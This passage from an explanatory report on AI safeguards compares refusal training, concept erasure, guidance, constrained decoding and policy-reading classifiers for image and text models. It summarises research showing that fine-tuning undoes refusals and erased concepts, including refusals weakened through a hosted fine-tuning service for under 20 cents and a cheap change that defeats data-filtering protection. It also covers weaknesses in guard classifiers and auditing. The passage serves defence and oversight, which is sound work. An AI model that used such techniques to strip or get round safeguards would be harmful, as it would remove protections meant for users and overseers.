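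Further fine-tuning can also undo the protection in the weights. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse methods designed to resist such fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

Erasure in image models is similarly fragile. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned models on other subjects after seven successful erasures of Van Gogh's style or golf balls. The erased concept returned in three of the seven cases. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that a short training run restored an erased style in several models, though the style stayed largely erased with one method.

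Aladawi and colleagues propose a hardening step after erasure. In one case, a classifier recognized Van Gogh's style after fine-tuning in at most 28.6 percent of images with this step, compared with 71.4 percent without it. They count this as complete protection because their threshold for a concept's return is 30 percent, but at the peak more than a quarter of the images still showed the style.

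A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text about biological hazards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the resulting model was more than 10 times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models protected after training. The model can still use dangerous information someone supplies in the prompt.

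That result is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed the filtered model in a way that took little compute and didn't alter its answers. The changed model then learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering, but they tested only one pair of models with a short training run, and the filtered model still scored lower on new questions, 54 percent against the unfiltered model's 60.

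Hosting doesn't remove the problem if customers can fine-tune the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. However, a hosted provider can inspect the training data, keep its filters running on the customized model and withdraw that model, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights.

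Staged release delays that loss of control. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model. It then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gives the developer time to find problems, but once the weights are public, a correction reaches only people who choose to install it.

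### Following a change of policy

If a provider decides to permit historical pictures of injury that it used to block, the fastest way is to edit a written policy that a classifier reads with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this as an advantage over training the policy into the model. In March 2026, OpenAI released rules for teenage users as prompts for the same classifier, with no new model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

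Classifiers with fixed categories are less flexible. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that an operator can exempt a category in Llama Guard but must retrain it to make structural changes. Retraining or editing the generating model also requires testing it again, and erasing more concepts can make the erasure less effective. When the brain-inspired erasure method removed five concepts from one model at once, its average success rate fell from 96.2 to 83.9 percent, and its success rate for nudity fell from 94 to 65 percent.

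The table compares the methods. What an outside auditor can examine depends on what the developer discloses.

| Method | After download | What a policy change requires | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it | Further training | Behavior, training data and weights |
| Concept erasure | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it | Further training or weight editing | Behavior, list of erased concepts and weights |
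| Guidance | User can switch it off | New negative prompt or a new classifier | Negative prompt or classifier |
| Constrained decoding | User can switch it off | New word list or grammar, or a retrained scoring model | Word list, grammar or scoring model |
| Classifier with fixed categories | User can switch it off | New threshold, or retraining for new categories | Category definitions and scores |
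| Classifier that reads a policy | User can switch it off | New policy text | Policy text, decisions and stated reasons |

A quick edit doesn't guarantee that the classifier will follow the new rule. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested image filters on pictures that one policy permits and another prohibits, such as nudity that is acceptable in a medical textbook but not on a family site. A filter earned credit only for handling the change of policy correctly on the same picture. Existing guard models scored at most 10.5 out of 100, and the best general-purpose model scored 50.6. The team's own filter, trained on such pairs of policies, scored 72.1.

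Models seem to apply new permissions more reliably than new prohibitions. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that seven models correctly allowed newly permitted content in 68 to 76 percent of cases but blocked newly prohibited content in only 38 to 57 percent. A provider that tightens its policy by editing the text could miss much of the content it meant to stop.

Text classifiers also have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of about 20 rules and asked which rules the conversation violated. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, found the exact set in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3 percent when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9 percent when it used unfamiliar, invented concepts. These figures understate how well GPT-5.5 would work as a filter, which only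 has to detect that some rule has been broken.

### What an outside auditor can see

A written policy is the easiest part to audit, because an outsider can read the rules and check decisions against them. Classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard also write out their reasoning, but that reasoning is weaker evidence, because Chance and Chang found in a test that the explanation can change while the decision stays the same.

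Rules trained into a model's weights are harder to inspect because an auditor usually has to infer them from the model's behavior and can miss a rare failure. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) is about identifying erased concepts in diffusion models, which could help an auditor check what a developer says it removed.

Published weights allow much deeper tests. Tse and colleagues recommend that auditors fine-tune a model to see what it can do without its safeguards, since ordinary prompts reveal only part of its worst behavior. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to run such tests on a hosted model. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organization FAR.AI attack versions of its classifier system.

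An outsider can measure how often a hosted service fails but often can't tell which layer was responsible. An audit of published weights tests the model alone, so it doesn't cover the filters a company adds when it hosts the same model.
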